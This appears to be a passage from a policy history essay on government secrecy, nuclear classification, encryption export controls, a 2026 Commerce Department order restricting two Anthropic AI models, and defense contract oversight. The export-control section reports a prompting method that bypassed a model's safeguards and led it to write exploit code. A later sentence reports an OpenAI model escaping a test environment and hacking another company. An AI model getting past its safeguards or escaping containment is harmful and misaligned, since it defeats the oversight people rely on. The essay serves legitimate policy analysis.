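Haywood added that the AEC's general manager had prohibited further work of this kind, yet the last of the 18 injections took place that July. The AEC was also short of medical oversight at the time. Its division of biology and medicine had no director until October 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *Research*, a chapter of the AEC's official history.

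The committee counted about 4,000 government-sponsored experiments from 1944 to 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers and probably did no physical harm, and many of the results appeared in medical journals. But the committee found that officials had kept some experiments secret because they feared embarrassment, lawsuits and a public reaction that might endanger their programs. In the case of the plutonium injections, secrecy removed the main ways of holding the doctors to account, because patients couldn't sue over injections they didn't know about and other doctors couldn't criticize a study they hadn't read. Secrecy did not cause the injections, since doctors of the period often experimented on patients without asking them.

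Some survivors and families learned the truth only in the 1970s. In 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified several of the patients, which helped bring about the federal inquiry. In 1996, about fifty years after the injections, the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people who had received plutonium or uranium.

The committee also examined a case with a better security argument for secrecy. In December 1949, the AEC and the Air Force deliberately released radioactive iodine from the Hanford plant in Washington State to test methods of detecting Soviet plutonium production from the air. Telling nearby residents beforehand might have revealed those methods. But the government did not tell them until 1986, when the information could hardly have helped the Soviet Union. People who had drunk local milk as children could have used it decades earlier.

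### How much secrecy protected

The best evidence in favor of nuclear secrecy predates any law on it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his American colleagues agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission. One of the papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, wrongly concluded that it would not, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water to use instead. Quist suggests that the German program might have been significantly different if its scientists had seen the American result. That is uncertain, but the physicists hid one specific, important fact from a particular enemy, with little loss to the public.

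The much larger wartime system did less well against spies. In 1944, the project's staff wrote in an internal history that investigators had prevented any substantial leak to foreign powers. Aftergood (2014) explains in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that this was wrong, because several Soviet agents and sympathizers had already penetrated the project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, which exploded in 1949, closely copied it. Rules against outsiders could not have stopped Fuchs, because he had official access.

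Spies might well have learned even more without secrecy. According to Aftergood, the project's security staff investigated about 100 suspected cases of espionage and corrected more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling secrets. But the strict separation of information also delayed the project's work in at least one case, and Quist cites an allegation that it nearly led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge.

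In 1997 a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan proposed to keep the useful part of government secrecy and cut back the rest. It described secrecy as a form of regulation, one that citizens can't assess because they don't know what is being kept from them. The commission wanted Congress to pass a general classification law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before keeping something secret. Most secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency justified an extension, and almost all after thirty.

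Congress never passed that law. A thirty-year limit would have released Haywood's instruction in 1977, when more of the patients' close relatives were alive, instead of in 1994. The limit would have made little difference to a spy like Fuchs, who was useful to Moscow because he passed on secrets while they were new.

### Could the government classify AI research?

Restricted Data rules already limit how AI companies can test their models. A model that gives someone a workable weapon design might be disclosing Restricted Data, but a company without cleared staff can't properly test for this because it isn't allowed to know which designs would work. Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, has therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has the necessary classified information. In August 2025 they announced a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations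 about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

Other proposals would restrict knowledge about AI itself. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI companies were failing to protect their most important technical ideas from China. He predicted that the government would eventually take over the leading work and move it into secure facilities. A 2024 report that the State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI recommended that the government consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models, which are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

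If the government hired the researchers or paid for the project, it could classify their work in the ordinary way. A born-secret rule for private AI would be much harder to write. The drafters of the 1946 law could not separate basic nuclear science from its applications, but they could define their subject by a few rare materials. AI has no equivalent, and the same technical advance may improve both a translation program and a cyberweapon. A definition broad enough to catch the dangerous work would also catch much ordinary software research.

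AI research would also be hard to classify because thousands of people around the world publish it, many leading researchers in the United States are foreign citizens who would struggle to get clearances, and companies have already released capable models for anyone to download. Szilard needed the agreement of a fairly small group of physicists and journal editors. A similar agreement among a few companies might protect a new training method for a while, but it would fail once an outside group found the same thing, as Hansen did with the hydrogen bomb.

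The government would also have to defend the rule in court, where the First Amendment protects scientific papers. Warren approved an injunction in the hydrogen bomb case under a specific statute and with sworn evidence from senior officials. A judge would probably ask for similar evidence about an AI paper, and it would usually be weaker because experts disagree so much about the risks. Model weights may get less protection than papers, but the law is still fairly unsettled. Secrecy orders would be easier to impose but also easier to avoid, because they apply to patent applications, and a company can keep its invention a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. The government has also tried to restrict private cryptography and the export of AI models under other laws.

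### Company secrets and the duty to disclose

AI companies already keep a lot of information secret, and they can keep it from the government as well as the public. When the AEC hid the plutonium injections from patients, a government agency at least knew about them. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of its technology. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* first reported the breach in July 2024.

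Companies can also use contracts to silence people who leave. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it or risk losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the reports, but until then the people best able to describe its safety work had a strong financial reason to stay silent.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use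 internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A company can remove trade secrets and security information from its published documents, but it must say what kind of information it cut and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than Haywood's procedure, which left readers unaware that a document existed. But the company first decides what to hide, much as the AEC did, and it has a similar interest in avoiding embarrassment. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so most citizens will have to rely on the state's anonymized annual summaries, which begin in 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

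New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. After amendments that brought it closer to California's law, it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates an AI office in the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

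Both laws rely on companies to report problems honestly, so it matters whether employees can contradict them. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections do not cover disclosures to newspapers, where most Americans learned about the plutonium patients. They also exclude engineers whose jobs don't involve safety, who would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's ordinary labor law.

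## Government control of private cryptography and of AI model exports

Until the 1970s, hardly anyone in the United States outside the government used strong cryptography, the techniques for keeping messages secret. Then banks and other companies began sending valuable data between computers, and university researchers began publishing work on cryptography. This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's own communications and breaks other countries' codes. The NSA did not own the private work, so it tried to influence it through technical standards and export controls. Export controls require a government license before goods, software or technical knowledge reach a foreign country or person. In June 2026 the government used them to restrict two of Anthropic's AI models.

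### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, asked for proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM submitted a design based on an earlier cipher called Lucifer. The bureau had few cryptographers, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

DES encrypts data with a 56-bit key, while one version of Lucifer had used 128 bits. Longer keys are harder to find by trying every possibility. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, objected that 56 bits was too short. In 1977 they described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. They estimated that it would cost about $20 million, which few criminals could have afforded but an intelligence agency easily could. The machine would try all 2^56 keys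 (about 7.2 × 10^16) in about 20 hours, and on average it would find the right one in half that time. Trying every 64-bit key would have taken it about seven months.

The bureau thought the machine would cost more and would not be practical until about 1990. The government renewed the standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The bureau had reasonable doubts about whether such a machine was practical in 1977, but the later renewals were harder to defend.

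Critics also distrusted the S-boxes, the tables that do much of the scrambling. IBM and the NSA would not explain how IBM had chosen the numbers in them, and some suspected that the NSA had planted a secret weakness.

The Senate Intelligence Committee published a short unclassified summary of its investigation in April 1978. It found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, and had certified that DES had no weaknesses the agency knew of. The committee also found that the NSA had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made the decisions. An internal NSA history by Thomas Johnson, which the agency later declassified, describes harder bargaining, in which the NSA wanted a 48-bit key, IBM wanted 64 bits, and they compromised on 56. Diffie and Hellman's machine would have tried every 48-bit key in less than five minutes.

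The committee, which had access to secret evidence, turned out to be right about the S-boxes. In 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack on ciphers, and DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith of IBM explained in 1994 that the designers had known about the attack twenty years earlier and had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it, but had kept quiet at the NSA's request. Until then the public had only the committee's word that the NSA had not weakened the S-boxes. Although the committee's conclusion was sound, it did not get anyone to lengthen the key.

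### Researchers, standards and the Clipper chip

In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. Vermeer recounts that the NSA tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding research in the field. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a symposium on cryptography could break the arms export rules. A Senate committee found that the employee had written on his own initiative, though Vermeer attributes the warning to the agency. Researchers still had reason to be nervous, and newspapers reported that the NSA was harassing scientists.

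The agency then argued its case in public, which was unusual for it. From 1979 it worked with the National Science Foundation and the American Council on Education, which led to an arrangement where researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Vermeer regards this as a success because both sides accepted that the security interest was legitimate but limited. The cryptographers mostly kept working, unlike the uranium centrifuge companies of the 1960s.

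In 1984 President Ronald Reagan gave the NSA a leading role in protecting sensitive but unclassified computer data. Members of Congress objected to letting an intelligence agency set rules for civilian computers. In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress gave the job to the Bureau of Standards, which soon became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and told it to draw on the NSA's technical advice. But the NSA still had far more money and expertise. In 1989 the two agencies set up a joint working group with three members from each, and in 1993 GAO reported that NIST was following the NSA's lead on certain cryptographic standards.

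In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen in. The NSA designed its cipher and classified it. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a data field with its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with a court order could read the serial number, collect the two halves of the chip's key and use them to decrypt the call.

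Because the cipher was secret, the administration invited five outside experts to inspect it. They found no significant weakness, but they had only a few weeks and examined the cipher rather than the whole system. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the system without seeing the cipher. The chip used a 16-bit checksum to decide whether the data field was genuine. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try fake fields until the chip accepted one. A user could then use the government's strong encryption without the police being able to decrypt the messages.

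NIST also asked for public comments and received about 320, of which two supported the plan. It adopted the standard anyway in February 1994. But the standard was voluntary for private buyers, and few people outside the government wanted a telephone whose keys the government held, so the administration gave up on the chip within a few years.

### Encryption as a munition

The government had more power over exports. Until 1996 it treated most encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a license from the State Department to sell them abroad, and the NSA reviewed the applications. From 1992 companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. The machine that Diffie and Hellman described in 1977 could have tried all of the roughly 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in about a second. In 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, used a network of ordinary workstations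 to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

The rules also produced odd distinctions. In 1994 the State Department decided that a book containing the source code of several ciphers could be exported without a license, but a floppy disk with the same code could not.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a license, and it told him he did. He sued in 1995. The next year Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed, two to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline,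 and that a rejected applicant had little chance of going to court.

The appeals court withdrew this opinion a few months later to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, although people often cite the case as if it settled the matter. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but left open how far the government could restrict exports.

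In November 1996 President Bill Clinton ordered the transfer of most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian technology with possible military uses. Exporters still needed a license, although the move appeared to be a concession to industry. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in a way for the government to recover keys. The industry's best argument against the controls was that foreign companies sold comparable products. Clinton's order rejected that argument, stating that exports could harm national security even if such products were available abroad, and that courts and the public could not examine the facts about them without exposing secrets.

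### Why the controls weakened

The government had already lost much of the argument outside the courts. A 1996 National Academies report on cryptography policy concluded that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had received security clearances and classified briefings. They reported that people could debate the policy reasonably well without the classified material, which weakened officials' usual reply that critics would agree with them if they knew the secrets.

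Vermeer traces the change mainly to the growth of the Internet. Once banks, shops and hospitals needed secure connections, the restrictions harmed ordinary American business. There is also some evidence that US software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. The consensus of the early 1980s also faded as the government stopped including companies in its decisions. By 1999 a majority of House members had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail products of any key length after a single technical review.

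Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, though the users who most worried the government could still get it. The controls also left weaknesses that affected Americans. Designers had built an option for weak "export-grade" encryption into common standards, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force modern software to fall back on it. In 2023 researchers found related problems in a radio standard used by police and other emergency services.

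Encryption was very hard to keep inside a country because a complete cipher fits on a few printed pages. An AI model with published weights can spread almost as easily, although the files are large and running them takes expensive computers. But most of the leading American models run only on servers that the developer controls or rents, and users only send requests and get answers. The developer can turn such a model off, even for people already using it.

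### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and was meant to refuse help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organizations could use it, to find and repair weaknesses in software.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting either model to any country or giving access to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

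The department calls this an "is-informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on civilian technology, can privately notify a company that a particular transaction now needs a license. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published proposal or public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but no letter had been used to cut off every foreigner.

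The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil, this legally counts as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt, but an engineer on an ordinary work visa is not. Anthropic therefore could not let some of its own researchers use the models they had worked on.

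Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was turning off both models for everyone. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice, so Americans lost access too, although the order did not mention them.

### The disputed evidence

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the administration's best-known account, given by David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by his account it refused. He claimed the method could help someone make a working cyberweapon and described the export control as a last resort.

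Some of this concern is credible. Anthropic described the unrestricted model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and better than all but the most skilled human experts. If someone had bypassed all of Fable 5's restrictions, hundreds of millions of people could in principle have used those abilities. Officials who had just seen a report of a bypass could not wait months for a published rule.

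Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had produced only minor findings that other public models could match. It also complained that it had received only verbal evidence before the order. Anthropic later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the report came from Amazon researchers, who had found a prompting method that got past the model's safeguards. The model had identified several software weaknesses and, in one case, had written code showing how an attacker could use one. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including several less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration.

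That is fairly strong evidence that this particular report revealed little new, but Anthropic ran the tests on its own product and had a large financial interest in the result. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also tested the safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new versions were extremely strong. If CAISI held that view before June 12, it is hard to see why the department sent the letter. The government has not published an assessment that would settle the question.

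The government may have had other motives. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. Some people suspected a grudge, which is unproven but understandable, since the Pentagon was already in a dispute with the company and had taken measures against it that a judge later called illegal and baseless (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

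Hoefer points out that the two sides were also applying different tests. Under Anthropic's test, the government would restrict a model only if it added to what an attacker could already do with other tools. The government may instead have been asking whether the model had a dangerous ability at all, even if other tools had it too. Hoefer finds this broader test harder to dismiss than its critics admit, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. But it could cover nearly every leading model. Clinton's 1996 order took much the same position on encryption, and the government abandoned most of it within about three years, when foreign products had become too common to ignore.

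### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also relied on a BIS regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal basis plausible on its face. He thought the model's weights fitted the law best, because they are technology that someone could copy and take away. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people the company needed to repair the safeguards. He also thought some of the model's answers could arguably count as controlled technology, if they contained information necessary for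 developing or using controlled cyberattack tools. A ban on all foreign access would then depend on showing that the safeguards could not stop such answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and BIS stated in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. The government could reply that a foreign company might send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover giving a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

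The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export unless they also transferred technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the agency lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using a country-specific provision to require a license for everyone, including Canadians and Japanese.

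The government's argument seems weak for ordinary users and considerably stronger for the weights, but no court has decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its statutory authority. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page from its law firm, Spencer Fane. Like the encryption cases, the suit lost its purpose when the government changed course.

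### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's staff began meeting officials within days. On June 26 Lutnick let the company provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

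Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, which the company said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the remaining risk (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers got access back the next day.

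In return, the company promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. It described part of this as a continuation of existing work, and the wider system of voluntary review before release was already taking shape. But a company negotiating under a worldwide license requirement would have found it hard to refuse, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much of the agreement it would have accepted anyway.

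### Who could check the Commerce Department

The letter was an effective way for the government to compel a private company, taking two of Anthropic's products off the market within hours. The government also had some means of learning about the models and judging them, through Amazon's report and CAISI's testing. But it had no published standard that connected a test result to a restriction, so Anthropic could not know in advance what would trigger an order, and other developers could not tell whether they would receive one too.

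Congress and the courts had a much harder time overseeing the department. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask for the technical evidence, the names of the evaluators and the criteria for lifting the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for identifying emerging technology. These were the right questions, but Lutnick could ignore a letter more easily than a subpoena.

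In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, answered some of them at a House budget hearing. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, and he pointed to CAISI as the office that does such work. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but he denied that the letter was based on a phone call. He also said that BIS had not put the letter through the review by other departments that license applications receive, because an is-informed letter does not require one. So the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which normally review individual license applications, had no formal say in the restriction on two models.

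The 2018 law exempts most export control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency, under which a judge might have demanded more. A company has to argue instead that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and such a case takes longer than the 18 days the order lasted.

Anthropic told the public about the order the same evening, but people saw the letter on June 16 only because Bloomberg had obtained a copy. They could read each side's description of the evidence but not the evidence itself. Officials had a fair reason to withhold details of a bypass until Anthropic had fixed it. That reason largely disappeared on June 30, and it never applied to the general standard they had used or to the results for other companies' models. In the 1979 hydrogen bomb case, the government at least had to submit sworn statements to a judge before it could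 stop a magazine from publishing.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. This position is partly self-interested, since a slower process would favor the company whose product is on sale. A law could address that by allowing an immediate temporary halt and requiring the department to show its evidence to a judge, in private if necessary, within a week or so. The encryption cases suggest that firm deadlines and a prompt hearing would also make such a law easier to defend under the First Amendment.

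### Rules since the withdrawal

Two House members introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Under their proposal, Congress would at least vote openly on a power that Lutnick had claimed by letter.

On November 15, 2026, BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. A supplier now needs a license to send such chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously told companies that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill to change that, but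 BIS issued the rule without waiting for Congress.

The new rule is much more open than the June letter. Companies can read its threshold and send comments until January 2027, although it took effect before the comments were in. But it covers chips and servers rather than the use of a finished model. It also formally repeals a Biden-era control on the weights of the most advanced models, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Weights were the part of a model that fitted export law best. BIS can also still use private letters, since the new rule lets it impose a license requirement by informing a company individually, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

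## Contracts and audits as a check on what governments paid for

The Commerce Department had to rely on a disputed reading of export law to restrict Anthropic's models. A government that is buying something can more simply write the powers it wants into the contract, and the company accepts them by signing.

A contract for a new weapon or reactor typically let the government inspect the contractor's books, approve designs before anyone built from them, station its own staff in the plant, and withhold payment for work that failed inspection. These rights work best together. For example, if a resident inspector rejects a badly made part, the government can refuse to pay for it. But the government has to think of each right before signing, since adding one later usually means paying for it.

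### Fees and overruns

The type of fee determines whether a contractor gains or loses when costs rise. Suppose a company estimates that a project will cost $100 million and expects to earn $5 million, but the project ends up costing $140 million. The result under four common types of contract is:

| Type of contract | Contractor earns | Government pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost plus 5 percent of actual cost | $7 million | $147 million |
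| Cost plus a fixed fee | $5 million | $145 million |
| Cost plus an incentive fee, with the contractor bearing a tenth of the overrun | $1 million | $141 million |
| Fixed price of $105 million | a loss of $35 million | $105 million |

A fee set as a percentage of costs rewards waste, and Congress banned such fees from military contracts as the United States rearmed in 1940 and 1941. A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract repays allowable costs and adds a fee agreed in advance. This removes the reward for waste but gives the company little reason to save. The company also has a reason to estimate costs high at the start, since negotiators often base the fee on the estimate. Government auditors have to decide which costs are allowable.

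Setting a fixed price, which looks best for the taxpayer, requires knowing roughly what the work will cost. Gosling notes that the Manhattan Project spent hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven processes and skipped the pilot plant stage. A sensible company would have refused to quote a fixed price for that work, or quoted an enormous one.

### The Truman Committee

In early 1941 the United States was spending more than $10 billion on rearmament, and Senator Harry Truman drove around the country to see how it was being spent. *The Truman Committee*, an account of his 10,000-mile tour, reports that he found contractors earning a fixed profit no matter how inefficient they were. On March 1 the Senate gave him a special committee with seven members and a budget of $15,000.

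The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program* describes how Senator Truman's committee investigated defense spending. Truman had studied a Civil War committee that he thought had abused its powers, and he wanted his own to be a "benevolent policeman". He asked the public on the radio to report irregularities, and thousands of people wrote in. The senators then inspected sites themselves, starting with nine Army camps, and found that cost overruns were normal. At Camp Blanding in Florida, the contractor had doubled its profits by breaking a ban on subcontracting. The contract for Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri included 17 miles of railroad to bring in building materials, but the line could not be finished in time, so trucks brought everything instead. The Army changed how it awarded contracts after the committee reported.

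The committee also looked at quality. At Wright Aeronautical, a maker of aircraft engines, an official testified that three engines marked ready to ship had been taken apart and found unfit to install. Employees said managers deliberately misplaced paperwork that identified bad parts. According to the Levin Center, which studies legislative oversight, the committee also found that the Carnegie-Illinois Steel Corporation had sold faulty steel for ships and falsified its quality reports. In December 1942 the Justice Department indicted Anaconda Wire and Cable for supplying defective wire to the Army and Navy. Defense Media Network's *Senator Harry S Truman and the Truman Committee* counts the indictment among the committee's results.

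Government inspectors were already working in the engine plant. One of them complained about rough bearings and was told that nobody could be too choosy in wartime. Some Army officials considered it insubordination to write to a politician about such problems. The government had the contractual right to reject the engines, but it needed an outside body to make its own officials use it.

Time credits the committee with 432 hearings, 1,798 witnesses, 51 reports and, "by some reports", savings of up to $15 billion. It assigns these totals to three years, but they probably cover the committee's whole life, which lasted until 1948. The Senate's historians say only that it saved "billions". No audit supports either figure, though the savings were probably large compared with the committee's tiny budget. Much of the benefit must have come from contractors who behaved better because they feared a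 visit, and that effect is very hard to measure.

Truman's success also depended on access. He could inspect army camps and engine plants, but he dropped his inquiry into the Manhattan Project when the Secretary of War asked him to.

### Taking back excess profits

Even an honest contractor could make very large profits without intending to. Companies had little experience of making tanks or bombers in large numbers, so their early prices were often far too high once production became efficient. The Renegotiation Act of April 1942 let the government reopen prices and recover profits it considered excessive. Officials generally looked at a company's war business over a whole year and considered its efficiency and the risk it had taken, so a company that cut its costs could keep more of its profit.

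The government recovered about $10 billion in this way, though wartime taxes would have taken much of the money anyway. Contractors objected that "excessive" was too vague, and that the law covered contracts they had signed before it passed. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1948 as a valid use of Congress's war powers. The law was a blunt but effective remedy for a government that knew less than its contractors. It depended on companies that sold mainly to the government and on a public that disliked war profits. Congress let the peacetime version lapse in the 1970s.

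### Plants that the government owned

DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, avoided the argument about profits. After the First World War, critics had called it a merchant of death, and it did not want to profit from another terrible weapon. It agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and it gave up any patents from the work. When the contract ended early, DuPont had to return 33 cents of its fee.

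The government owned Hanford and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The AEC kept this arrangement after 1947, with companies and universities operating the plants and laboratories it owned. In principle, this gave the AEC nearly all the control an overseer could want, because it set the budget, owned the product, kept staff at the sites and could replace the operator without buying the factory.

But the owner also wanted plutonium, and it could be as reluctant as the operator to stop production. At the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado, the Department of Energy paid its contractor, Rockwell, its costs plus performance bonuses. The contract gave the department every right it needed to find environmental, safety and health problems at the plant, but GAO reported in 1989 that the bonuses had not adequately reflected them. In June of that year FBI agents raided the plant to look for environmental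 crimes. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

### Access to records and the skill to read them

GAO's founding law did not mention companies. In 1951 Congress partly filled this gap by requiring negotiated contracts, those the government awarded without sealed bidding, to let GAO examine the contractor's relevant records until three years after final payment. The Supreme Court limited what counted as relevant in 1983, when it ruled that GAO could not use this clause to see what the drug company Merck spent on research, marketing and administration, because the government had bought its drugs at fixed prices and those costs were not tied to the contracts.

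Checking records afterwards doesn't help much if the price was wrong from the start. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 required contractors on many negotiated contracts to hand over their cost data before agreeing a price, and to certify that it was accurate, complete and current. If a company quotes $12 million for a component without disclosing that a supplier has offered it for $10 million, and the government later finds out, it can cut the contract price by the $2 million and the profit added to it.

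The government still needed people who could tell whether the component was any good. In 1962 the budget director, David Bell, studied this problem for President John F. Kennedy with the heads of the Defense Department, the AEC, NASA and other agencies. The Bell Report recommended continued heavy use of contractors. But Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021) quotes its finding of "a serious trend toward eroding the competence" of the government's research establishments, partly because contractors were hiring away the best people. If this continued, officials could only accept their contractors' technical advice.

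The report's most useful insight was that contracts that could each be justified separately could together leave the government unable to manage its own research. Kennedy (1962), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, urged Congress to raise federal salaries to levels reasonably comparable with private ones, and Congress adopted that principle later that year.

The Defense Science Board (1962), a panel that advised the Pentagon, agreed with most of this. It blamed the weakness of government laboratories on poor pay, bad regulations and a lack of important work. But it worried that the "effective technical supervision" recommended in the Bell Report could become so rigid that officials would tell contractors exactly what to do and drive out creative people. Officials can misuse their expertise in this way, but an agency without expertise can interfere just as much and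 is more likely to do so in the wrong places. NASA showed the value of a competent customer in 1965, when its own managers reviewed its main Apollo contractor and found serious faults.

### The C-5A

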